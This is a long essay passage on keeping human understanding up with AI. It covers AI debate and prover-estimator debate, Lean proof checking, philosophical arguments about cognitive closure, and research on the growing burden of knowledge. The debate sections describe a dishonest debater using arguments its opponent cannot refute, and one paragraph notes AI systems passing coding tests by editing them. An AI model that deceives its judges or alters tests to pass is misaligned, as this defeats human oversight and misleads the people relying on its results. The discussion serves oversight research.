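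The verifier in these results is a computer program that never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when the verifier is a person. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Someone who does each check correctly 99% of the time will complete twenty checks without an error only about 82% of the time. Fatigue makes this worse, so the best number of checks for a person may be well below that for a program.

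### Debate

The polynomial method does not work when a claim depends on human judgment. It replaces "no" and "yes" with 0 and 1, then evaluates the computation at other numbers, such as 17. A person can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but cannot say what that judgment would be at 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both main results are false for computations that rely on a judge whose reasoning nobody can write out as a formula.

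AI debate is an attempt to get a similar advantage for ordinary questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the person doesn't have to find them alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a version in 2023 in which one AI writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it disputes, and people judge only that step. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first AI has to leave out studies with clear flaws, and estimates how likely a person is to agree with each decision. Suppose it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a certain study flawed, and the other AI objects.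 Raters then look at that study, and the first AI wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the review is.

This guarantee has demanding assumptions. The AI must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full given enough time. Both systems must predict human judgments accurately, and the conclusion must not change much when those judgments shift slightly. The theory also treats human judgment as the standard of what is correct, so it can't reveal a mistake that people consistently make.

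If debaters had unlimited computing power, the judge would need to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for a computation made of *s* simple logical operations, the judge needs at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. For a billion operations this is about 33 bits, which a person could take in within a few seconds even at 10 bits per second. Doubling the computation adds one bit. If machine work doubled every 3.6 months, the judge would have to read one more bit every 3.6 months, and a fixed ceiling on human bandwidth would hardly matter.

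A dishonest debater can exploit the limits on what a real opponent can compute. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a debater named Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one range. But to show which one, he would have to find a factor, which neither of them can do in a reasonable time. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right. Similar arguments appeared in earlier experiments with debate.

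In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to locate the mistake. He estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true claim, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little.

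To win, an honest Alice must know whether the claims she relies on are true. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change its conclusion only slightly. If she can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. The debate also rewards honesty only on average, so it can still go wrong on particular questions. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the present coauthors found and corrected the error, so even people who rely on checking need someone to understand how the checking works.

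*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to each individual question. It illustrates stability with a claim that most published papers on a subject support some assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If she is wrong about the majority, no more than 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these errors by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance by checking ten. But if Alice says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

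The saving multiplies when claims rest on further claims. If each claim rests on 99 others, five layers deep, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of reaching a false one in a single debate is at least 1 in 4⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so a few thousand debates would almost certainly expose a lie. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better without assuming more about how human judgment works.

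In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate because it needs two equally capable AI systems with suitable incentives, one of which has to be truthful. Their method uses a single AI and works if a small share of wrong human judgments would not change the answer. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority view. If 11 people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time.

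However, a majority doesn't help if everyone shares the same misconception. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats such errors as a weak point of debate. Even occasional errors may do more harm than their number suggests. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that must learn a judge's standards from the verdicts. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, a good learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels. But Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debates, a small rate of wrong verdicts leads to a rate of wrong answers many times higher, and more practice may never fix this.

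### How a proof assistant works

A single false step can invalidate a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and a proof assistant such as Lean for mathematical claims.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement must either be an axiom, a rule everyone accepts at the start, or follow from two earlier statements in a fixed way. For example, if the list already contains "6 is even" and "if 6 is even, then 36 is even," the next line can be "36 is even." Checking such a list takes patience but no insight, so it is an ideal job for a computer.

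Lean uses a different set of rules but the same principle. A person or an AI writes the main steps, and software fills in the many small ones between them. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows the rules. The AI and the rest of the software can be unreliable or even deceptive, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules. People have to trust the axioms, the kernel and the computer that runs it, but they can reduce the risk by checking the proof again with an independently written kernel.

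The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Mathematical statements can be wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

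Someone therefore still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what they meant. This can be far less work than reading the proof, because a one-line theorem may have a million-line proof. Checking the statement is easiest for famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis (a later section covers the checks on its proof), since mathematicians had studied the statement for more than a century before AI helped to prove it in November 2026. It is harder when a machine also invents the theorem, because even one line may use many unfamiliar definitions, all of which the reader has to learn to know what the machine has proved.

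### What a check leaves out

Most questions have no formal statement, and writing one can be harder than answering the question. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI that carries out a social science study. It could calculate hundreds of statistics, report the most surprising one, and still satisfy every written instruction, because nobody would think to tell a competent researcher not to do this. They also point out that AI systems learning to program have passed tests by editing them. Debate can handle some unwritten standards because people judge the disputed steps, but a debater has to raise the right objection first.

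Some good answers may also come without an argument that people could check. Lechner and colleagues suspect that AI's main advantage over people will come more from facts it has learned about the world than from computing power. A system that has studied millions of medical scans might predict a disease very accurately from a pattern that it can't break down into steps. Doctors could test its accuracy by waiting to see who falls ill. This works when the system makes thousands of predictions that come true or fail within months, but not for a single decision whose effects take decades to appear.

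People also can't work out what to ask next just from knowing that an answer is correct. Suppose a town asks an AI for the bus timetable with the shortest average journey, and a proof confirms that no timetable is faster. The new timetable saves time by dropping a slow route that 30 patients use to reach a clinic. Someone who understood why it was faster would notice the missing route and ask who had used it. They might then decide that the average journey was the wrong thing to minimize. The town could add a rule to protect the clinic route and ask for another proof, but it couldn't learn from the first proof that it needed to.

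## Are some ideas beyond human minds altogether?

With enough patience, someone could work out why the new bus timetable was faster, but patience might not help with some ideas. A dog that lived for a thousand years still wouldn't learn what a prime number is, and some ideas may be as far beyond people. If so, better notation, interfaces and explanations wouldn't make them understandable, and people could only check the machine's results. If people lack only time and memory, they could in principle understand any idea, and the question is how much time and effort it takes to learn.

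### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument that some ideas are beyond human minds altogether in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Armadillos, for example, are closed to arithmetic. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume mistakenly thought people do. Such a mind might notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why. It could never form the idea of a molecule, so the rise in pressure would always be a mystery to it, even though the explanation is ordinary physics.

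McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but that people can't find it. When they look inward, they see their experiences, but not how these depend on the brain. When they look at the brain, they see things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to explain a feeling. He thinks they can't infer the property either. People usually form ideas of things they can't see by extending what they can see, so they think of a molecule as a very small object. But scientists who observe only the brain's physical workings need only more physical properties to explain them, so they never have a reason to introduce the property that explains experience.

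McGinn suspects the missing theory is simpler than many that people have mastered, and says larger brains wouldn't help our descendants if they still formed concepts in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also believed in such limits, but in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn, he writes that either we aren't smart enough or we are "smart in the wrong way," and that these may be the same thing.

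Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument gives little reason to expect ideas beyond human minds in mathematics, where AI now produces some of the reasoning that people find hardest to follow. His argument depends on the premise that people form concepts from perception and introspection, and he acknowledges that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither.

His 1993 book also makes a broader conjecture, which Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, describes as the claim that people can understand something only by breaking it into simple elements that combine according to laws. If so, people might never understand why a neural network predicts a disease well from a million faint clues. Vlerick replies that economics, climate science and epidemiology rely heavily on statistics and don't seem to fit this pattern either.

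### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch believes that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can. He argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can imitate any other. A universal computer is one that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An old laptop can do any calculation that a supercomputer can, only more slowly. Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that technology can remove those limits.

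David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* disputes the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues that if the brain lacks speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it lacks something that no machine can supply, only superhumans can explain part of the world, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. He makes no exception for consciousness. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told the journalist John Horgan that nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery.

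McGinn's example of the gas is a good answer to the charge that ideas beyond human minds would be supernatural, because molecules are natural even if some minds can't conceive of them. Deutsch is more convincing when he says that limits on human understanding are arbitrary, since anyone can declare a hard problem closed and stop working on it. But such limits could still exist even if positing them doesn't help researchers.

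### Having a theory without picturing it

A group of philosophers rejects McGinn's conclusion without going as far as Deutsch. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, say that McGinn confuses having a true theory with finding it intuitive. People can do either without the other:

| | The theory is true | The theory is false |
|---|---|---|
| **People grasp it intuitively** | Germs cause disease | The sun circles the earth |
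| **People don't grasp it intuitively** | Quantum mechanics, perhaps | A wrong theory that also baffles people |

McGinn's arguments are about bafflement, but he concludes that people will never find the true theory. Vlerick and Boudry point out that he gives no reason why scientists could not find it and still be baffled by it.

People can represent things they can't picture, such as the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Four coordinates describe each corner, and each coordinate is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, which makes 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Anyone can follow this calculation, though probably nobody can picture a tesseract as they picture a cube.

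In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) add that McGinn and others who share his view consider only one brain working alone. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since, but the aliens would have been wrong, because people developed mathematics and instruments and worked together. Vlerick makes a similar point about McGinn's remark that humans shouldn't even attempt to fly, since humans fly in airplanes even though they can't by flapping their arms.

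McGinn might reply that tools add power, while the problem of consciousness needs a different kind of thought. Vlerick answers that tools also change how people think. Kant argued that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently. Intuition can also improve with practice. According to Boudry and colleagues, quantum physicists often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, though they still need the mathematics. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be like a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall.

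Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a problem permanently closed to human minds must show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools nobody has invented yet. This is a fair demand of McGinn, who was very confident, but nobody could ever meet it, so the failure to meet it doesn't show that the right tools exist. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have refuted an argument for closure without proving that human minds are open to everything.

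Boudry and colleagues defend a weaker claim than someone trying to keep up with machines would want. They accept that one day nobody may be able to grasp some scientific theories, even if those theories are accurate and usable. Such theories would be a success for science, but they might leave people relying on results they couldn't explain.

How serious this limit is depends on what it means to grasp an idea. Someone who can't picture a tesseract can still explain why it has 32 edges, work out how many a five-dimensional cube has, and notice a wrong answer. This kind of understanding doesn't require a mental picture, but it does require more than following instructions.

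### Executing and grasping

Deutsch argues from what a brain can compute to what a person can understand. With enough time, pencils and paper, a person can execute any program by carrying out its steps one by one. But the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese and answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. That person might give excellent answers without any idea what they say.

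An AI model is also a long list of simple steps. Suppose it needs 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word. Someone who did one per second without sleeping would take about 6,300 years to produce one word. If they kept going until they had a complete proof, they would have carried out every step of the machine's reasoning, but they might not understand any of it.

Even if the person, the rules and the paper together understand the proof, as some argue, the person still can't explain it, adapt it or notice when it fails. Running the machine's program directly in someone's brain would raise the same difficulty, because it might create a second thinker there without teaching the first anything.

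Deutsch's own example of apes shows that universal hardware doesn't guarantee understanding. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guesses that someone could program an ape with a human mind by intricately changing its neurons. If so, an ape's brain can already run the right program, but no amount of teaching will get an ordinary ape to understand quantum theory. People might need similar changes to their neurons to understand some of the ideas that machines produce.

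Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says that a universal machine comes with almost no knowledge built in, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to program it. He thinks people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticizing them, and that there is no higher level of this ability for machines to reach. The theory of computation doesn't prove that there is no higher level, though he may be right. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch allows that there could be several levels of universality and only tentatively assumes that there aren't.

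A limit on how much working memory can hold can act like a limit on the kinds of ideas people can understand. People who can't relate five interacting factors in their heads could still use paper and a formula to calculate the right answer for any particular case. More time would help them do the calculation, but it might not help them grasp the pattern. This supports Fodor's suspicion that the two limits may be equivalent.

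### A thousand years of reading

Vlerick and Boudry don't count a lack of time as cognitive closure, because closure concerns what people could know in principle. But someone who has to approve a machine's plan by Friday can't use an explanation that takes a thousand years to read. A person reading 200 words per minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would read 24 billion words in that time.

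Deutsch told Patel that lifespan and speed limit what people can do. His example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ trips, and a computer that checked a billion per second would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. Better methods solve a problem of this size easily, so whether a problem takes too long to solve depends on the method as well as the speed.

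The same is true of explanations. Suppose a machine's argument takes one day to read now, and that its arguments double in length every 3.6 months, like the tasks AI can do. If the explanations grow in proportion, one will take a working year to read after about 2.4 years, a 40-year career after 4 years, and a thousand working years after 5.4 years. If each doubling instead adds one day of reading, the explanation will take only about 19 days to read after 5.4 years. The second case is possible only if people can compress the material into layers of abstraction.

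Deutsch proposes speeding up human thought with the same technology that makes machines fast. This would work if it sped up people's own thinking, but computers mostly do the work outside people's heads, and current brain implants are slower than fingers. Patel also doubted that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. Dividing a thousand years of reading among a thousand people would reduce it to a year each, but only if they could understand their parts separately.

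A limit on how much people can take in could therefore stop them from following machines within a few years, whether or not some ideas are beyond human minds altogether. This limit would also leave more room for improvement than a limit on which ideas people can grasp, because shorter explanations would help.

### What would count as evidence

The history of science seems to support Deutsch, since people have come to understand many ideas that once seemed impossible. But this record is biased because it can't include ideas that nobody could think of. A capable machine could provide the missing cases by using theories that people had not found.

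The best test would use a theory short enough that its length couldn't explain a failure to understand it. A machine would show that the theory works by making accurate predictions with it, then teach it to able, willing people in many ways. They could work together and use any tools they liked, but they would have to answer questions about new cases themselves. If they were still guessing after years of study, but learned other theories of similar length normally, the result would favor McGinn. If their scores kept rising with hours of study, it would favor Deutsch. If they kept improving but more and more slowly, it would fit what Boudry and colleagues expect.

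A flat score could also mean that the machine was a bad teacher, so the result would need to hold across several machines and many kinds of explanation. Motivation is another difficulty. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, and compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. That may be true of many people, but if he explains every failure as not wanting something enough, no result could count against his theory. Researchers would have to measure effort, for example by hours spent studying, before they saw who had succeeded.

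## Does the growing burden of knowledge outrun better tools?

Even if people can understand any idea, they first have to learn the ideas it rests on, and each discovery may add to what they must learn. The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a newcomer must learn before reaching the frontier of a field. Tools ought to reduce this burden, because someone with decimal numerals and a search engine can learn more in a year than someone without them. Records of inventors, scientists and mathematicians offer some evidence of whether newcomers have had an easier time as tools improved.

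### Study longer, or learn less of the field

The economist Benjamin Jones imagines a field in which people need to know A, B and C to discover D. Once someone has discovered it, the next generation has to learn A, B, C and D before it can go further. Each researcher has to decide how long to study. In *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008), a researcher who stops studying at age *E* and dies at age *T* has a lifetime output of

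*f*(*E*) × ∫ *g*(*a*) d*a*, taken from *a* = *E* to *a* = *T*

where *f*(*E*) is how productive that much study makes them and *g*(*a*) is their natural ability at age *a*. Another year of study raises the first term but leaves fewer years for research, so they should stop when the loss equals the gain.

Suppose someone starts studying at 20, retires at 60, and can discover nothing until they reach the frontier. If that takes 5 years, they have 35 years for research. If it takes 13, they have 27, which is 23% fewer. The loss is greater if people have their best ideas when young.

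Researchers can avoid some of the extra study by specializing. A chemist can become an expert in both metal alloys and organic compounds, or only in alloys. Jones expresses this as

years of study = breadth of expertise × distance to the frontier

We have to infer the distance from the formula because nobody can measure it directly. If study time rises by 10% while breadth falls by 20%, the distance must have grown by about 38%, because 1.1 / 0.8 = 1.375. Experts with narrower knowledge also need one another's help more often, so a growing burden should produce larger teams as well as later starts and narrower careers.

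### A century of inventors

Jones collected the ages at which 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 notable inventors did their best-known work. The average rose by about six years over the 20th century, partly because the whole population got older. Jones used census data to separate out this effect for the Americans in the sample. He estimates that great innovators typically began active research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the late start by producing more in later life, so their lifetime potential for innovation fell by about 30%.

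The world wars tested whether the training was necessary. Some future Nobel winners had finished their first degree but not their doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They completed the doctorate about two years later in life than others did, which suggests they had to make up the training they missed.

Ordinary inventors show the same pattern. In *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009), Jones studied US patents from 1975 to 2000. Inventors' age at first patent rose at a rate of six years per century, and average team size grew by more than 10% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to switch areas of technology between consecutive patents. If they studied for longer while becoming more specialized, the amount they had to learn to reach the frontier must have grown.

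Research teams grew in almost every field. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. In the 1950s, a single-author paper was more likely than a team's paper to be among the most cited, but by 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely to receive at least 1,000 citations. Expensive equipment explains some of the growth in teams, but social scientists need much less equipment, and the share of their papers with more than one author still rose from 17.5% to 51.5%.

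### Mathematics on its own

Mathematics is a good place to look for the burden of knowledge because it needs little equipment and is the field where AI reasoning is now hardest to follow. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 people who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at a first paper in one of these journals rose significantly, as did the number of coauthors and the number of references in single-author papers.

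Brendel's doctoral thesis, *Die Last des Wissens* (2018), gives the ages at which 840 mathematicians published their first article, including only those who did so between 25 and 45. The average age rose by roughly a year per decade, but more slowly in later years. According to the American Mathematical Society, the average article in its journal *Transactions* has doubled in length since the 1960s.

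The evidence on specialization is less clear. In *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, Agustín-Aquino (2026) sampled 401 authors from a database of mathematical papers and compared them with a 2005 survey.

| Mathematicians | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at first article | 28.3 (1950) | 33.4 (2013) |
| Papers with more than one author | 19% (1955) | 57% (2000) |
| Average number of coauthors | 2.9 (2005) | 8.5 (2026) |
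| Authors of at least two papers who published in four or more areas | 16% (2005) | 30% (2026) |

The increase in the last row contradicts the simple claim that researchers have narrowed. Some of it may come from longer careers, which give people time to publish in more areas. Larger teams could also produce it, because a specialist who joins projects in four areas appears in the database under all four, even if coauthors supply most of the knowledge. Economists, however, did narrow by a stricter measure. Brendel compared each economist's first two solo papers and found that 33.2% of economists changed fields between the two in 1973, but only 14.4% did in 2014.

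These results suggest that a community can keep expanding what it knows while each member knows a smaller share of it. But how well a team's members communicate limits what the team can do, and the time they spend explaining things to one another isn't counted as time spent learning the field.

### More researchers for the same growth

If the burden makes researchers less productive, the economy should need more of them to grow at the same rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple formula (their Jones is Charles Jones, another economist):

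growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. Clancy reviews this evidence alongside other studies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and reaches the conclusion in the title.

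Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentages, so steady absolute gains show up as falling productivity. Suppose 100 researchers add 10 points a year to a technology's performance. When performance is at 100, that is 10% growth, but when it reaches 1,000, the same 10 points is 1%. The researchers' measured productivity has fallen tenfold, although they contribute as much as before. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

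Keeping pace with machines depends on exponential growth. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. By the catch-up formula, a tool that gave every researcher a one-time tenfold gain in productivity would offset the decline in research productivity for about 43 years. The same gain would last about a year against machines whose task length doubles every 3.6 months. Tools could therefore have come close to keeping up with the burden throughout the 20th century and still be far too slow now.

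It is hard to say how close better tools came to keeping up. Researchers in 2000 had computers and databases that nobody had in 1930, and productivity fell 41-fold even with their help. The underlying work became 41 times harder if the tools made no difference, and 164 times harder if they made each researcher four times as effective. Output might have stopped growing without them, but no country tried doing modern research with the tools of 1930, so the data can't separate the effect of the tools from the growing difficulty of the work.

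The rising numbers therefore don't prove that tools failed. The extra difficulty may have used up all the gains from better tools, as with the chip designers at Intel.

### Funding, credit and longer training

Scientists may start later for reasons other than how much they must know. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that almost 18% of principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, were 36 or younger in 1980, but only about 3% were by 2010. It describes specialization as very likely one cause. Funders might also have come to prefer applicants with long records. Nintil's *Age and science* considers whether funders are biased against the young, and quotes an estimate that the general aging of the workforce explains 13% of the rise in scientists' average age.

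Jones doubted a version of the funding explanation, in which longer training serves mainly to show grant committees that a researcher is reliable. He argued that economists who won the Nobel Prize rarely needed large grants, yet they also did their best work at increasingly late ages. He also doubted that people studied longer because they expected to live longer, since most of the added years of life come after the age at which people make great discoveries.

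These replies are more convincing for prizewinners than for ordinary researchers. A graduate student who stays in training for two more years because there are no jobs will be two years older when they publish, whether or not they needed to learn more. Team sizes are similarly hard to interpret because authorship practices can change. If laboratories start to list technicians they would once only have thanked, the average number of authors rises without any change in how people work.

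The burden of knowledge is therefore probably not the only cause of these trends, but it explains more of them than other explanations do. Scarce grants, for example, might delay first discoveries, but they don't explain why inventors became less likely to change fields. Testing what the same people needed to know would give more convincing evidence than these averages.

### When new theories replace old ones

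Knowledge can grow without making newcomers learn more. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post critical of Jones's account, begins with the usual signs that knowledge accumulates, such as longer encyclopedias and more known species and particles. But a biologist doesn't have to memorize the new species, and a good theory can remove the need to learn many facts. Students today learn long division without studying the methods that once made it a subject for experts.

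Physics is the best example. Nobel-winning physicists got younger in the first decades of the 20th century. Their average age was lowest in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics became established, and has risen since. Jones suggests that the failure of the old theories left newcomers with less to learn before they could contribute. Kellogg School of Management (2011) adds that the share of great contributions to physics that were theoretical peaked in 1933. This suggests another explanation, that young people may do better at theory than at experiments, which take longer to learn and set up. Other sciences had no similar dip, so Jones concludes that revolutions of this kind are rare.

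Smaller simplifications may be more common. Suppose newcomers to a field must learn 1,000 ideas, and every decade researchers add 100 more while better theories and textbooks make 5% of the total unnecessary. The burden grows at first but levels off at 2,000 ideas, where the 5% removed equals the 100 added. Mathematicians' age at first publication follows a similar pattern in Brendel's figures, where it rose for decades and then began to level off, although a few more years of data could easily change that.

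The result depends on the number of additions staying the same each decade. If researchers instead add 10% of the total each decade, the burden grows by about 5% per decade indefinitely. If machines raised the additions from 100 to 1,000 per decade, the burden would not level off until it reached 20,000 ideas. To hold it at 2,000, people would have to make half of what they know unnecessary every decade.

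More publications do not always mean more ideas, though. The European Mathematical Society reports that the number of publications described as mathematical has risen sharply since 2010, partly because some publishers will print almost anything for a fee. Newcomers can ignore most of those papers, but they need someone to tell them which ones.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

A discovery that makes earlier work unnecessary should change what later researchers cite. This idea is the basis of a score for how disruptive a paper is. For a given paper, count the later papers of three kinds: *i* is the number that cite it but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *k* is the number that cite only its references. The score is

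*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

A score of 1 means that everyone who cited the paper cited none of its references, and −1 means that everyone who cited the paper also cited its references. For example, if 60 later papers cite only this paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is 0.4.

Park, Leahey and Funk stated their conclusion in the title of a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. If they are right, researchers now have fewer chances to skip earlier work, and the burden of knowledge will keep growing.

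The main objection is that the score can fall without any change in how original the research is. Suppose the paper in the example had cited more references. Some later papers that cited it but none of its original references would happen to cite one of the added ones, and many unrelated papers would count toward *k*. If the numbers became 40, 40 and 120, the score would drop from 0.4 to zero. Reference lists did get longer, in mathematics as elsewhere, so average scores would probably have fallen anyway.

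Missing data can create the same impression. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because *j* and *k* are both zero. If a database left out the references of many old papers, those papers would look more disruptive than they were.

Researchers can correct for this by dropping papers without recorded references and comparing papers with reference lists of similar length. But the second correction may remove too much. If recent papers cite more because they depend on more earlier work, longer lists are a result of the burden, which is how Brendel and Schweitzer interpret them. Whether science has become less disruptive remains uncertain, and the answer depends partly on why papers now cite more.

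AcaWiki's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* summarizes a 2019 study by Wu, Wang and Evans of 42 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects. As teams grow from one person to 50, disruption falls by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. A growing burden of knowledge could therefore make itself worse, because specialists form larger teams, and larger teams produce fewer of the discoveries that would let newcomers skip earlier work. But large teams may also choose projects that extend existing ideas, and they tend to cite more, which lowers their disruption score.

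### What AI does to the burden

AI could lighten the burden in any of the ways Jones's model allows. A good tutor shortens the years of study, and an assistant that knows a neighboring field lets someone work more broadly or without a coauthor. It could also add to the burden by producing more for people to read.

The best early evidence that AI helps people work outside their field comes from software. The designers who worked with Matuschak can now develop interface ideas with coding agents. Developers in Demirer and colleagues' study also took on more projects after adopting AI tools. This may mean they worked in more areas, though two projects can require the same knowledge.

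In Jones's terms, the designers' breadth increased without further study or another human on the team. But the agents supplied the programming knowledge, and the designers gained none themselves. They could use an interface to see whether it worked. A biologist who relies on an AI for a study's statistics has no such quick check, and would have to learn some statistics to know whether the analysis was sound. AI seems to reduce the knowledge needed to produce work in an unfamiliar field much more than the knowledge needed to judge it.

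Evidence on learning itself is weaker. Pixton noticed only a small benefit to his understanding of mathematics, and the students who used Google's interactive textbook were studying a school subject. Neither result shows that AI shortens the time it takes to reach a field's hardest problems.

The additional reading is easier to measure, and code reviewers at the company studied by He and colleagues already had more of it than they could keep up with. If AI halves the time needed to understand each item but doubles the number of items, keeping up takes as much time as before. People can ignore some items, as the reviewers did, but someone has to decide which ones are safe to ignore.

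The burden of knowledge is growing in AI research too. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find* found that the average numbers of authors and references per AI paper have risen in both journals and preprints, with teams growing especially fast in preprints. The analysis doesn't separate newcomers from senior researchers, so part of the increase may reflect researchers' career stages rather than the demands of the field.

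Large amounts of new mathematics have arrived suddenly before, though on a smaller scale. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) describes a study of what happened when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians' work became widely accessible. Mathematicians who published in several areas had more impact than specialists before the collapse, but less afterwards. The proposed explanation is that people need deep knowledge of an area to use new results quickly when many arrive at once.

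If AI has the same effect, the proofs that OpenAI released in autumn 2026 should push mathematicians toward narrower work, even as AI tools make broader work easier. An important difference is that Soviet mathematicians already understood their results and could explain them in person, whereas some AI results have no human expert to ask. An AI that could explain its results equally well would remove much of that difference.

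The measures used so far will be slow to show which effect is stronger. If AI tutors shortened a doctorate by two years starting in 2026, the first students to have them throughout would not finish until around 2030, and the effect on the average age at first discovery would take longer still. Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking chemists to learn enough biology to solve a set of problems, letting half of them use AI while they study, and then testing everyone on new problems without it. If the AI group reached the same score in half the time, the AI would have helped them learn faster. If they solved problems well with the AI but did poorly on the test, they would have been relying on it instead of learning the biology.

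## Can AI turn a vast machine proof into something people understand?

In autumn 2026, mathematicians received hundreds of AI-generated results with no human expert to explain them. Then came a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read. Many mathematicians turned to AI for help understanding this work. Their efforts are an early test of AI-assisted representation design on some of the hardest reasoning that machines have produced.

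### The October release

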